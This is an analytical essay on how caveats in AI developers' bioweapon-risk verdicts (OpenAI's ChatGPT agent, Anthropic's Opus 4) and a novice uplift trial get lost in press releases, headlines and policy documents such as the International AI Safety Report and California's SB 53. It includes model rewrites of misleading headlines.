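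Experience may influence people more than wording does. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018) put 137 people in a shielded room with a Wi-Fi antenna that the participants believed was working. Everyone had read that no harm was known to occur below the exposure limits, and about half had also read official advice on reducing exposure. The antenna gave off nothing, but 61 per cent thought they had sensed its field at least once. Those who had read the advice did not report significantly more symptoms than the others.

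By the end of the experiment, participants thought Wi-Fi slightly less dangerous than they had before. The fall was statistically significant among those who had read only the basic text (from 2.56 to 2.33 on a five-point scale) but not among those who had also read the advice (from 2.59 to 2.49). The difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so the results don't establish that the advice cancelled the reassurance. The researchers thought the cause of the fall was probably the experience of sitting near an antenna and coming to no harm, rather than the text.

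If so, the experience of using a chatbot may matter more than any verdict. Hundreds of ordinary conversations about recipes and emails could convince people that warnings about weapons are exaggerated. Those conversations are almost no evidence about the risk, because the danger comes from a very small number of other users. Uneventful phone use is at least some evidence about whether phones are safe, because any harm would come to the person using the phone.

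Researchers could avoid most of these analogies by using real verdicts. They could randomly assign people to read Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 as published, the same text with a probability range, or a version that called the model "provisionally" ASL-3. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the average in the phone studies, they would need about 540 people for each version, or roughly 1,600 in all, fewer than took part in Germany and Greece. They should ask readers whether the company has shown that the model can help make a weapon before asking how worried they are, since someone who answers "no" and then "very" has understood the announcement.

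## Where caveats are lost between report and headline

A finding about an AI model usually passes through several people before it reaches the public. Testers produce results, a company summarises them in a system card, its staff announce the finding or discuss it in interviews, a reporter writes a story, an editor adds a headline, and other people repeat the story in newsletters, speeches and briefings. Any of them can drop the caveat, and most have a reason to. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens to findings about AI and weapons, but researchers have measured it in health news, where findings reach the public in much the same way.

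### From test results to a label

Some caveats are lost before any journalist is involved, because a company has to make a decision. Under its framework, OpenAI either applies the High safeguards to a model or does not, so staff must reduce the results of many imperfect tests to one label.

The ChatGPT agent system card contains qualifications that a label could not convey. The product apparently changed while SecureBio was testing the model, from carrying out long chains of searches to answering after one short step, and it scored below o3 on questions from two private benchmarks. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 scored 43 per cent on the questions about faulty laboratory protocols, just above the expert median, but o3 fell below the median after OpenAI did more to remove results that might have come from looking up answers. OpenAI also applied the label to biology and chemistry together,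 although it focused on biological tests and used them as indicators for both.

Researchers who sort their results into "significant" and "not significant" lose information in a similar way. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) called for an end to the practice in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, a comment in Nature with more than 800 signatories. They thought that at the last talk their readers attended, a speaker had probably claimed there was "no difference" between two groups because the difference was not statistically significant, and that the speaker's own chart often showed a difference. They also reported a survey of published papers on the same mistake, treating a non-significant result as no effect. Many scientists therefore make the same mistake as journalists who read a null result as an all-clear.

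The usual defence of significance thresholds is that people who must decide yes or no need a cut-off. A 2019 statistics blog post, *abandon retire statistical significance your chance to sign a petition*, quotes Amrhein and colleagues' reply that regulators and businesses should instead weigh "costs, benefits, and likelihoods". The same reasoning can justify a precaution against an unproven danger. The blogger liked their article but preferred an estimate with its standard error to the exact P values it recommended.

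The abstract of Hong and colleagues' trial of novices gives a P value for the main result but not its confidence interval, which appears in the body of the paper. A reporter who reads only the abstract learns that the difference was not significant, but not that the result is compatible with AI doubling a novice's chances. Amrhein and colleagues want to rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals", according to *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019), a summary by EASE, an association of science editors. The name might make it harder to treat an interval that includes 1 as proof of no effect.

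### From the report to the announcement

A press officer has to interest busy people in a long document, and a scientist giving an interview can't add footnotes. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did.

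| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Judging by the published counts, about 70 to 85 per cent of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release. Reporters sometimes added their own exaggeration, but far more often they repeated what a university had sent them.

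The researchers compared causal claims on a seven-point scale that ranks "might increase cancer risk" below "can increase", and "can increase" below "increases". Several headlines about AI verdicts strengthened claims in a similar way, changing "might" to "can" or to a plain verb.

Sumner and colleagues warned that their study could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, because something in a paper could have misled the press officer and the reporter independently. They also did not judge whether a stronger claim might be justified because the paper's authors had been too cautious. But they had other evidence that releases are the main source of science news. They did not put the blame on press officers, since scientists usually help write and approve the releases. They mainly blamed growing competition and self-promotion among universities, combined with pressure on journalists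 to do more in less time.

AI companies face at least as much competition as universities and have fewer outside checks. A university's press release summarises a paper that a journal's reviewers have read, whereas an AI company writes the system card, the announcement and the interview answers itself. This also makes it easier for the company to correct the problem. When OpenAI's staff wrote "classified" where the card had "treat", the company needed no outside agreement to fix it.

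Press officers might exaggerate because they expect it to win coverage. At least one news story followed 59 per cent of releases with exaggerated advice, compared with 52 per cent of the others, and the gap was also about seven percentage points for the other two kinds of exaggeration. None of the differences was significant, and Sumner and colleagues reported no evidence that exaggeration increases coverage. But this is also a null result, and the upper ends of its confidence intervals are 21 to 27 points, so the study does not rule out a useful gain in coverage.

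### What reporters do with a caveat

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested edits to real press releases. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases just before issuing them. Each release was randomly assigned to get suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories without knowing which version the reporters had received.

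When the researchers had suggested better-matched wording, 56 per cent of news headlines fitted the evidence, compared with 52 per cent when they had not. The difference was significant but small, partly because press offices had already become more cautious on their own. Even without a suggestion, 82 per cent of releases on observational studies made suitably cautious main claims, so the groups barely differed. This fits with *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, in which Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported a fall in overstated releases after the 2014 study, although other things may have caused it.

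The gap was much wider when Adams and colleagues ignored the random assignment and looked at what each release contained. News headlines fitted the evidence 60 per cent of the time when the release had a well-matched headline, compared with 32 per cent when it had a poorly matched one. This comparison is weaker because the two sets of releases may have differed in other ways.

The result on explicit caveats is the one that matters most for AI verdicts. When a press release included a sentence about the limits or strength of the evidence, 20 per cent of news stories included one too. When it did not, fewer than 1 per cent did. Because most stories omit the caveat even when the release includes it, a developer who wants readers to know about its doubt has to put the doubt into the main claim as well, where a reporter cannot easily cut it.

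Caveats did not seem to reduce coverage. In the randomised comparison, 53 per cent of releases assigned a caveat led to news, compared with 56 per cent of the others, and the difference was not significant. Adams and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other kinds of caution but say that nobody has confirmed this. A company's doubt about its own product might interest reporters more than a doubt about wine and cancer.

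Reporters may also worry that a source who admits doubt will look unreliable. According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Jensen (2008) tested this by having college students read cancer stories, such as one on whether lycopene, a substance in tomatoes, prevents prostate cancer. *Simplifying Science*, which seems to describe the same experiment, gives the number of students as 910. When a study's own scientists expressed more doubt, the students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more, and did not think them less expert.

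Later results were more mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes another experiment by Jensen's group, in which people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers raised the doubts than when the study's own scientists did. Other researchers have found that trust falls when experts contradict each other. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a further test by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues with 1,082 people, found that hedged stories left readers less fatalistic. A story that quotes OpenAI's own admission might earn more trust than one that sets OpenAI against a critic. But the evidence comes from cancer research, where readers are less likely to suspect the scientists of commercial motives.

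The National Communication Association reports that nearly two-thirds of the cancer news in one study contained some uncertainty. Jensen and colleagues, however, wrote that science coverage rarely includes caveats. These claims may be about different things, since a story can mention conflicting evidence about cancer without describing the weaknesses of the study it reports.

### Headlines, and people who repeat them

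Newspaper headlines normally come from a sub-editor, who is one step further from the source than the reporter. Konnikova (2014), in *How Headlines Change the Way We Think*, offers the traditional excuse that "Caveats don’t fit in single columns" and that interested readers will find the details in the story. She gives the example of a Daily Express headline that called air pollution the leading cause of lung cancer. The story had called it a leading *environmental* cause, and smoking was still the main cause. Leaving "without safeguards" out of a headline about an AI model similarly removes a limit on the claim.

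Reading the full article may not correct the impression left by a misleading headline. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, 2014) gave Australian students the same articles under different headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 per cent in a year but fallen by 10 per cent over a decade. Some students saw it headlined "Number of burglaries going up" and others "Downward trend in burglary rate". In a surprise quiz, students who had seen the misleading headline got 46 per cent of the answers right and the others got 58 per cent, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*. Pacific Standard called this "12 percent worse", but the gap is 12 percentage points, or about a fifth.

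The students still correctly predicted from the factual articles that burglaries would fall. With the opinion pieces, a headline about the dangers of genetically modified food did not harm their memory of the article, but it led them to predict higher health costs than the evidence supported. Ecker and colleagues think that headlines steer people towards one interpretation, which they then struggle to revise.

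A story about a "cannot rule out" verdict resembles both the factual and the opinion pieces in the study. It reports the company's doubt, a fact that readers may forget, and many such stories also set a worried scientist beside a sceptical one, as the opinion pieces did. If the results carry over, Fortune's headline could mislead even people who read as far as the caveat. The study had only 51 participants, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how large the effect is.

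It also suggests why a finding loses more hedges when other people pass it on. Someone writing a newsletter or briefing a minister may be working from the story, or from memory of it, and is likely to remember best what the headline stressed. They usually also want the finding to support a point. The campaigner who changed "might be capable of helping" to "makes it easier" was warning people about AI, and the think tank that replaced "could" with "would" was arguing against regulation.

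### Rewriting the ChatGPT agent verdict

The table gives three invented reports of OpenAI's July 2025 verdict. The accurate ones could be worded differently and still be accurate.

| | Overstates | Falsely reassures | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | ChatGPT agent can help novices make bioweapons, OpenAI confirms | OpenAI finds no evidence ChatGPT agent can help make bioweapons | OpenAI unsure if ChatGPT agent could help novices make bioweapons, adds safeguards |
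| Opening sentence | OpenAI has confirmed that its new ChatGPT agent can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. | OpenAI has found no evidence that its new ChatGPT agent could help anyone make a biological weapon, but has added safeguards as a formality. | OpenAI has released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards as a precaution, because it thinks the model may be able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm but lacks definitive evidence. |
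| Line for a briefing | ChatGPT agent has crossed OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons. | ChatGPT agent is below OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons. | OpenAI is treating ChatGPT agent, before safeguards, as High capability in biology and chemistry, without having established that it is or giving a probability. |

"Confirms" is wrong because OpenAI did not confirm anything about the ability. Replacing "can" with "unsure if ... could" puts the doubt in the main verb, where an editor cannot cut it. "Guide a beginner through making" implies help from start to finish, while OpenAI's threshold requires only meaningful help. "Bioweapons" in the headline is a slightly narrower shorthand for OpenAI's phrase "severe biological harm."

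The reassuring version is reassuring mainly because it omits the word "definitive". OpenAI lacked definitive evidence, but it did have some evidence. The seven specialists it invited rated the model's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. The version should also say "a novice" instead of "anyone", because the specialists saw more uplift for people with training. "As a precaution" avoids the suggestion in "as a formality" that OpenAI saw no danger, and the clause beginning with "because" gives OpenAI's reason.

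The two misleading briefing lines contradict each other, but both make the mistake of placing the model on one side of a threshold when OpenAI had not. "Treating" describes what OpenAI did. "Before safeguards" is there so that an official doesn't assume the public can use the model without them, and "or giving a probability" is there so that the official doesn't supply one. "And chemistry" matches the actual label, although a longer briefing should explain that OpenAI relied on the biological tests.

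The accurate headline has 12 words and the overstated one has nine. An editor short of space can cut "adds safeguards" and still have an accurate 10-word headline.

### Rewriting the trial's null result

The trial of novices is harder to report because the numbers can support either mistake.

| | Overstates | Falsely reassures | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | AI makes beginners 42 per cent better at virus lab work, trial finds | AI is no help to beginners making viruses, trial finds | Trial finds no clear gain for lab beginners using 2025 AI, but can't exclude a doubling |
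| Opening sentence | AI makes untrained people 1.4 times as likely to complete the steps needed to make a virus, according to the largest public trial of its kind. | AI does not help untrained people make viruses, according to the largest public trial of its kind, in which people without it did better. | Few people with little laboratory experience could complete a set of tasks modelled on making a virus, with or without AI from mid-2025, and the trial was too small to show whether AI had halved their chances or doubled them. |
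| Line for a briefing | Trial of 153 novices: 86 per cent probability that AI helps people make viruses. | Trial of 153 novices: no significant difference, so AI adds no risk. | Trial of 153 novices: 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without it finished (ratio 0.79, 95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62). This excludes a fivefold uplift but not a doubling, and says nothing direct about 2026 models or trained users. |

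Hong and colleagues did publish the figure behind "42 per cent better", but it comes from their combined model of all five tasks, and its uncertainty range includes no benefit. The word "makes" implies an established effect. The accurate version uses the registered main result, and its phrase "no clear gain" allows for a gain too small for the trial to detect.

The 86 per cent in the overstated briefing is the probability that AI helps at least a little with a typical task of this kind, not that it helps a lot or helps anyone make a dangerous virus. The accurate line replaces it with the counts, which an official can check.

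In the reassuring version, "is no help" turns a failure to detect a difference into a finding that there is none. "Does not help" also extends the finding to every model, so the accurate sentence gives the date of the models. "People without it did better" is literally true but almost meaningless, because the difference was one person. "With or without AI" conveys the main point, that few people in either group succeeded. The trial does not support "so AI adds no risk," because it did not test trained people or measure the chance of an attack.

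"Untrained people" becomes "people with little laboratory experience" because about half of the participants were studying biological subjects. "Make viruses" becomes "tasks modelled on making a virus" because the participants did the tasks separately, and the virus they tried to produce was harmless.

The accurate headline mentions a doubling but not a halving. That emphasis is reasonable for readers who want to know whether AI is dangerous, since only the upper end of the interval bears on that question. The opening sentence also mentions the possible halving.

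In their one-sentence summary, the authors wrote that the models did not substantially increase completion "but were associated with a modest performance benefit". A reporter who quotes only the first half reassures readers too much, and one who quotes only the second half reports a benefit that the trial did not establish.

### Questions for a developer

A reporter or official who has only a system card's summary can ask the developer for what the summary leaves out. The answers were already public in the two cases.

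| Question | OpenAI on ChatGPT agent | Active Site on its trial |
|---|---|---|
| What did you test? | Answers to written questions, some computer tasks, and specialists' judgments of a model that did not refuse; no beginners in a laboratory | 153 beginners doing laboratory tasks, with several AI models or only the internet |
| What size of effect can you exclude? | No figure | Fivefold or more, but not a doubling |
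| What would change your verdict? | No score that would have cleared the model | Better models, more practised users or a larger trial could change the result |
| Who checked it? | Outside specialists tested the model; OpenAI made the decision | Assessors who did not know which group each result came from |

The first question needs follow-ups. Which version did the developer test, and did it have safeguards? Could the model look up the answers? Did the product change during testing, as ChatGPT agent apparently did? If a label covers chemical weapons, did anyone run chemical tests? Did the developer compare people using the model with people who had only the internet? If not, the developer has measured the model's knowledge, and a reporter should be wary of writing that the model "helps" anyone.

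A developer that reports "no significant uplift" should be able to give both the largest uplift consistent with its data and the level of uplift that would worry it, so that a reporter can compare the two. OpenAI's staff may be unable to give the second figure, because the company's definition of High capability doesn't include a number. If they can't, that is worth reporting, because the verdict then rests on judgment.

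The third question is most useful before the results are in. A developer can say which result would make it remove a safeguard and which would make it add one. Anthropic had said further testing might clear Opus 4, so reporters could have asked a few months later whether it had done that testing and what it found. If a developer cannot name any result that would change its mind, its verdict is a policy, and a reporter should not present it as a finding about the model.

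Saying that outsiders checked a model can mislead, because checking may mean running tests, reading the evidence or agreeing with the conclusion. Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tried out ChatGPT agent, and two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours testing what it would answer. OpenAI then described their findings in its own system card and chose the risk label itself. A reporter could accurately write that SecureBio had tested the model, but not that it had confirmed OpenAI's label. It also matters whether the outside testers were free to publish their own conclusion and who paid them.

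## What lawmakers and governments have done with these verdicts

Since 2023, officials and their advisers have tended to cite "cannot rule out" verdicts as a sign that the evidence is growing, and then to ask companies to publish more of it. They have seldom treated a verdict outright as proof of a danger, as a reason for precaution, or as too weak to act on.

### The 2023 Senate hearing

On July 25, 2023, almost two years before the company released Opus 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee about a six-month study of whether AI models could help people misuse biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that models at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". His main claim was that, without safeguards, there was "a substantial risk" that models would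 fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He urged senators to write policy for the models they would face by then.

Senators of both parties expressed alarm, according to Bartz's (2023) Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, wanted to "use this hearing to write laws". Bartz reported Amodei's statement that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon, but her quotation of his finding ends before the words "incompletely and unreliably". *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, a list by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quotes Amodei's forecast without the condition about safeguards, though he may have left it out when he spoke.

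His forecast was roughly right about timing. He named the period from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic issued its verdict on Opus 4 two months before that period began, and in April 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1. But a model can cross CB-1 without being able to fill in every missing step.

Amodei asked Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release, while admitting that the science of such tests was "in its infancy". The law would have needed a rule for models that neither pass nor fail. Treating uncertain results as failures might prevent developers from releasing their most capable models, but a law that treated them as passes would not have affected Opus 4. Anthropic's own policy at the time of Opus 4 was to allow release in uncertain cases, with stricter protections.

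### The International AI Safety Report and its summaries

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an official international account of the verdicts. The UK government commissioned it after a 2023 summit and provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. But independent researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write the report, and they do not speak for the governments or make policy recommendations.

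The verdicts became more prominent with each edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The first (2025), published in January, warned that rapid progress on tests was making it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". By the October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers had responded to that difficulty with a "precautionary approach". The update described the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested".

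*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed the verdicts among the year's main developments. It reported that several companies had released models with additional safeguards after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could "meaningfully help novices" develop biological weapons. It made the point at least four more times in slightly different words, such as "could not exclude" and "unable to confidently rule out".

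Most of these differences are harmless, but only two of the five versions include "meaningfully". Without it, the finding is that the companies could not rule out even slight help, which is true of nearly every model and of a good textbook. OpenAI's threshold requires meaningful help, and Anthropic's requires significant help.

The single sentence also covers three different findings. In a separate box, Bengio and colleagues explained that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence", that Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show its threshold had been crossed, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning alert. Google designed its alert to go off before a model reaches the critical level, so the alert is a positive result on a lower threshold, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were unsure whether their models had crossed the threshold itself.

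Elsewhere the writers were less careful, describing "a recently published real-world uplift study" in which AI gave substantial help with "bioweapon acquisition proxy tasks". The study is apparently Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4. "Proxy" is accurate, but "real-world" could lead a minister to think the trial involved laboratory work. They did add that larger studies were needed.

Five summaries of the 2026 edition show what happened to its verdicts after publication. The official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), is the closest to the original. BISI, a British think tank, published *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Security Management, a magazine for security professionals, published *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, also published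 a summary. The only government summary is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a short web page last updated in June 2026.

| Summary | Mentions the companies' added safeguards? | Gives the doubt as the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Yes | Yes: testing "could not rule out the possibility" |
| BISI | Yes | Yes, in almost the same words |
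| Security Management | Yes: "To try to prevent this type of abuse" | No |
| Inside Privacy | No | No, but it reports "substantial uncertainty" about real-world risk |
| Australian government | No | No, and it does not mention biological weapons |

These writers left out the doubt in the verdicts, whereas some headline writers in 2025 had presented the verdicts as proof. Security Management reported that AI can lower the barriers to making weapons and that developers added safeguards in response, so its readers would reasonably think the developers had established the danger. Its writer quoted one sentence but left out the next, which contains "could not rule out".

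BISI expected the biological findings to "dominate near-term policy discussions", but it combined the verdicts on chatbots with a survey of specialised biological software. The survey found that 23 per cent of the best tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5 per cent of those, or about 14 per cent of the best tools, were fully open source. The chatbot verdicts are about products that companies control and can restrict, so they offer governments little guidance on software that anyone can download.

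Ministers were even more general. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, did not mention weapons or the verdicts in his foreword or in the press release. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government hosted the 2026 summit, praised "dangerous capability thresholds" in his foreword but did not mention that several companies could not tell whether their models had crossed one.

### California's use of the verdicts

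California is the best place to look for influence on a law because its officials documented the process. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred the release of AI models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what the models could do, and he asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final version on June 17, less than a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.

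Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence of weapons risks from novices had "grown" since their draft, and that AI developers' own reports revealed "concerning capability jumps". They cited Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next model might well need ASL-3 protections, the company's decision on Opus 4, and OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices meaningfully. They also quoted an early warning about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it concerned cyberattacks.

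They reversed Anthropic's statement about Opus 4, writing that the company had added safeguards because it "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Anthropic had said that it could not rule out the *need* for them. The reversed version is also true, since a company that does not know whether a safeguard is necessary cannot rule out that it is unnecessary, but that is no reason to add one. A careful reader could work out what the writers meant, but not from that sentence alone.

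The writers were also inconsistent about how much the findings proved. A paragraph later, they wrote that Opus 4 had "demonstrated" weapons-related abilities, such as helping users obtain sensitive biological knowledge. Yet they had earlier listed biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence" and called that evidence "inconclusive". They recommended that policymakers ask what AI adds to the risk people already face from tools such as search engines, the comparison an uplift trial makes.

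They cited inconclusive evidence as a reason for "evidence-generating" policies, such as requiring companies to publish test results, giving outside researchers access to models, and collecting reports of harm. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a rule that makes companies disclose what they know is useful whichever way the answer turns out. Weak evidence is usually used to argue for waiting, as when ITIF cited null results against regulation in 2024.

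News coverage of the California report made the verdicts sound firmer. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) repeated the claims about more evidence and "capability jumps". A news story quoted in Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms* credited Anthropic with saying that Claude 4 models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic", but the wording is almost exactly Perrigo's in Time, not Anthropic's.

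### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, took up the group's recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53. When the California Senate passed it on May 28, 2025, it mainly protected whistleblowers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). By July the bill also required large developers to publish their safety plans and test results.

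The opening summary of the July analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), cites no company's verdict. The committee's staff justified the bill with what Bengio's group calls the "evidence dilemma", that governments may act too early on weak evidence or too late if they wait for strong evidence. They also quoted Newsom's remark that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur". This argument for precaution depends little on Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.

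Wiener's office came closer to using the verdicts as evidence. In September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, the office's release *What They Are Saying* quoted the passage about growing evidence and "concerning capability jumps", adding "including OpenAI and Anthropic" in brackets. It left out the sentence on what Anthropic could not rule out and the word "inconclusive", so readers would learn that the companies had reported a rising danger but not that they were unsure of it.

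The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that legislators had weakened the bill by then. Several of the changes affect how much the public can learn from a verdict.

| Subject | Bill with the July amendments | Bill in September |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Publish them, and disclose when a model exceeds one | Publish how the company defines and assesses them |
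| Test results for a released model | Publish the results of any risk assessment | Publish summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Outside checks | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits; the company states how far outside evaluators took part |
| Models used inside the company | Publish risk assessments | Send confidential summaries to a state agency |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

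The July duty to disclose when a model "exceeds" a threshold would not have covered the verdict on Opus 4, because Anthropic had not determined that the model exceeded one. The duty to publish test results is more useful here, since it applies whether a company finds its model dangerous, finds it safe or cannot tell. A system card can satisfy this duty, so the law partly requires what Anthropic and OpenAI already did.

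The law lets companies decide what to do when they cannot rule out a risk. A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. If the framework requires protections whenever the company cannot rule out that a model poses the risk, as Anthropic's did in 2025, that commitment becomes enforceable. But a company could also adopt a framework that requires no protections in that case, and comply with that. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

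The definition of catastrophic risk covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people, but excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. That exclusion is close to the idea of uplift, but a model may help a novice mainly by finding, combining and explaining published knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues suspected in their computer study. A company could argue that the law does not cover such help, even though it would raise a novice's chances of success.

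After SB 53 became law, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the law for providing "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relying on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could easily defend "cannot rule out" as such a statement, and without audits few outsiders could show that the company knew more than it admitted.

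New York's legislature passed its own frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, within weeks of the Opus 4 verdict. The timing does not show that the verdict changed anyone's vote.

There is better evidence that the companies' frameworks influenced legislation than that their verdicts did. Anthropic (2026) claims that the principles behind voluntary frameworks like its own "helped to inform" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The company has an interest in saying so, but Wiener's office also described SB 53 as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments. The bill's requirement to define and assess thresholds closely resembles what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already doing.

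The verdicts have a weaker connection to SB 53. Committee staff wrote that the bill implements the academics' recommendations, and the academics cited the verdicts. But Newsom had commissioned the academics in 2024, and they published their draft two months before Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. They also relied on historical cases, such as the tobacco and oil companies that hid or misrepresented what they knew. The verdicts strengthened an argument already under way, and nobody involved has said the outcome would have been different without them.

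### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it expected the policy's thresholds to influence others as well as govern its own models. Once a model crossed a threshold, the company would use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to require protections too. In February 2026, when it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that this part of the plan had mostly failed.

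According to this account, some models clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity." In biology, its example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the researchers finished. Anthropic's doubt was enough to justify protections on its own models but made "a weak external case" for asking everyone else to adopt them.

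This is the clearest statement by any developer that a "cannot rule out" verdict is a poor way to persuade people. It fits the reasoning behind the verdicts, because a company can take precautions based on its own doubts, but a government that imposes the same precautions on the company's competitors has to justify the burden to people who may think the danger much less likely.

Anthropic's explanation should be treated with caution. The company offered it while replacing some firm commitments with public goals that it would grade itself on, and unclear science is a more comfortable reason to give for that than commercial pressure. It also named an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone as causes, so nobody can tell how much the ambiguity mattered. Congress had passed no testing law in the two years after Amodei's testimony either,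 when the company was warning about future models and had no ambiguous verdict to explain.

California's experience suggests that the ambiguity hindered some kinds of law more than others. Legislators need to show that models are dangerous enough to justify making every developer install ASL-3 protections, but they can cite the ambiguity itself as a reason to make developers publish their test results.

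The federal government's most forceful step against particular models in 2026 was the Commerce Department's June order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News reports attributed the order to cybersecurity concerns, not to a weapons verdict. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the department had published neither the order nor its reasons.

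### The letter on DNA orders

In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and keep records of them. Such a law would not depend on settling what any AI model can do. Many sellers already screen voluntarily. Dozens of scientists and national security specialists also signed the letter, as did some of the sellers, including Twist Bioscience, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

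The signatories claimed only "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers which have kept weapons from bad actors "will meaningfully erode". This is weaker than Anthropic's verdict on Mythos Preview two months earlier, but the letter needed wording that all its many signatories could accept. Screening costs little compared with a pandemic, so by the reasoning that Kaplan applied to Opus 4, a real possibility is enough to justify it.

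Screening orders for synthetic DNA also avoids several of the disputes about the verdicts. Like the rules that ITIF preferred, it does not single out AI, so even a reader who thinks chatbots add little risk could support it. It would also work against an attacker using a model whose developer had published no tests. Bengio and colleagues think ordering synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, so orders are a sensible place to look for attackers. But screening would do nothing about chemical weapons or someone who obtained a dangerous organism another way.

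Fortune's headline again went further than the source. The letter was about the possibility that barriers will erode, but according to the headline, the executives had warned Congress that "AI is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". A member of Congress who saw only the headline would think the companies had confirmed the danger.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026, four months before the letter supporting it came out. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the two think tanks that organised the letter, hoped it would show lawmakers that AI companies and DNA sellers agreed. He called the proposal "noncontroversial", but the bill was still moving slowly through Congress when the letter came out.
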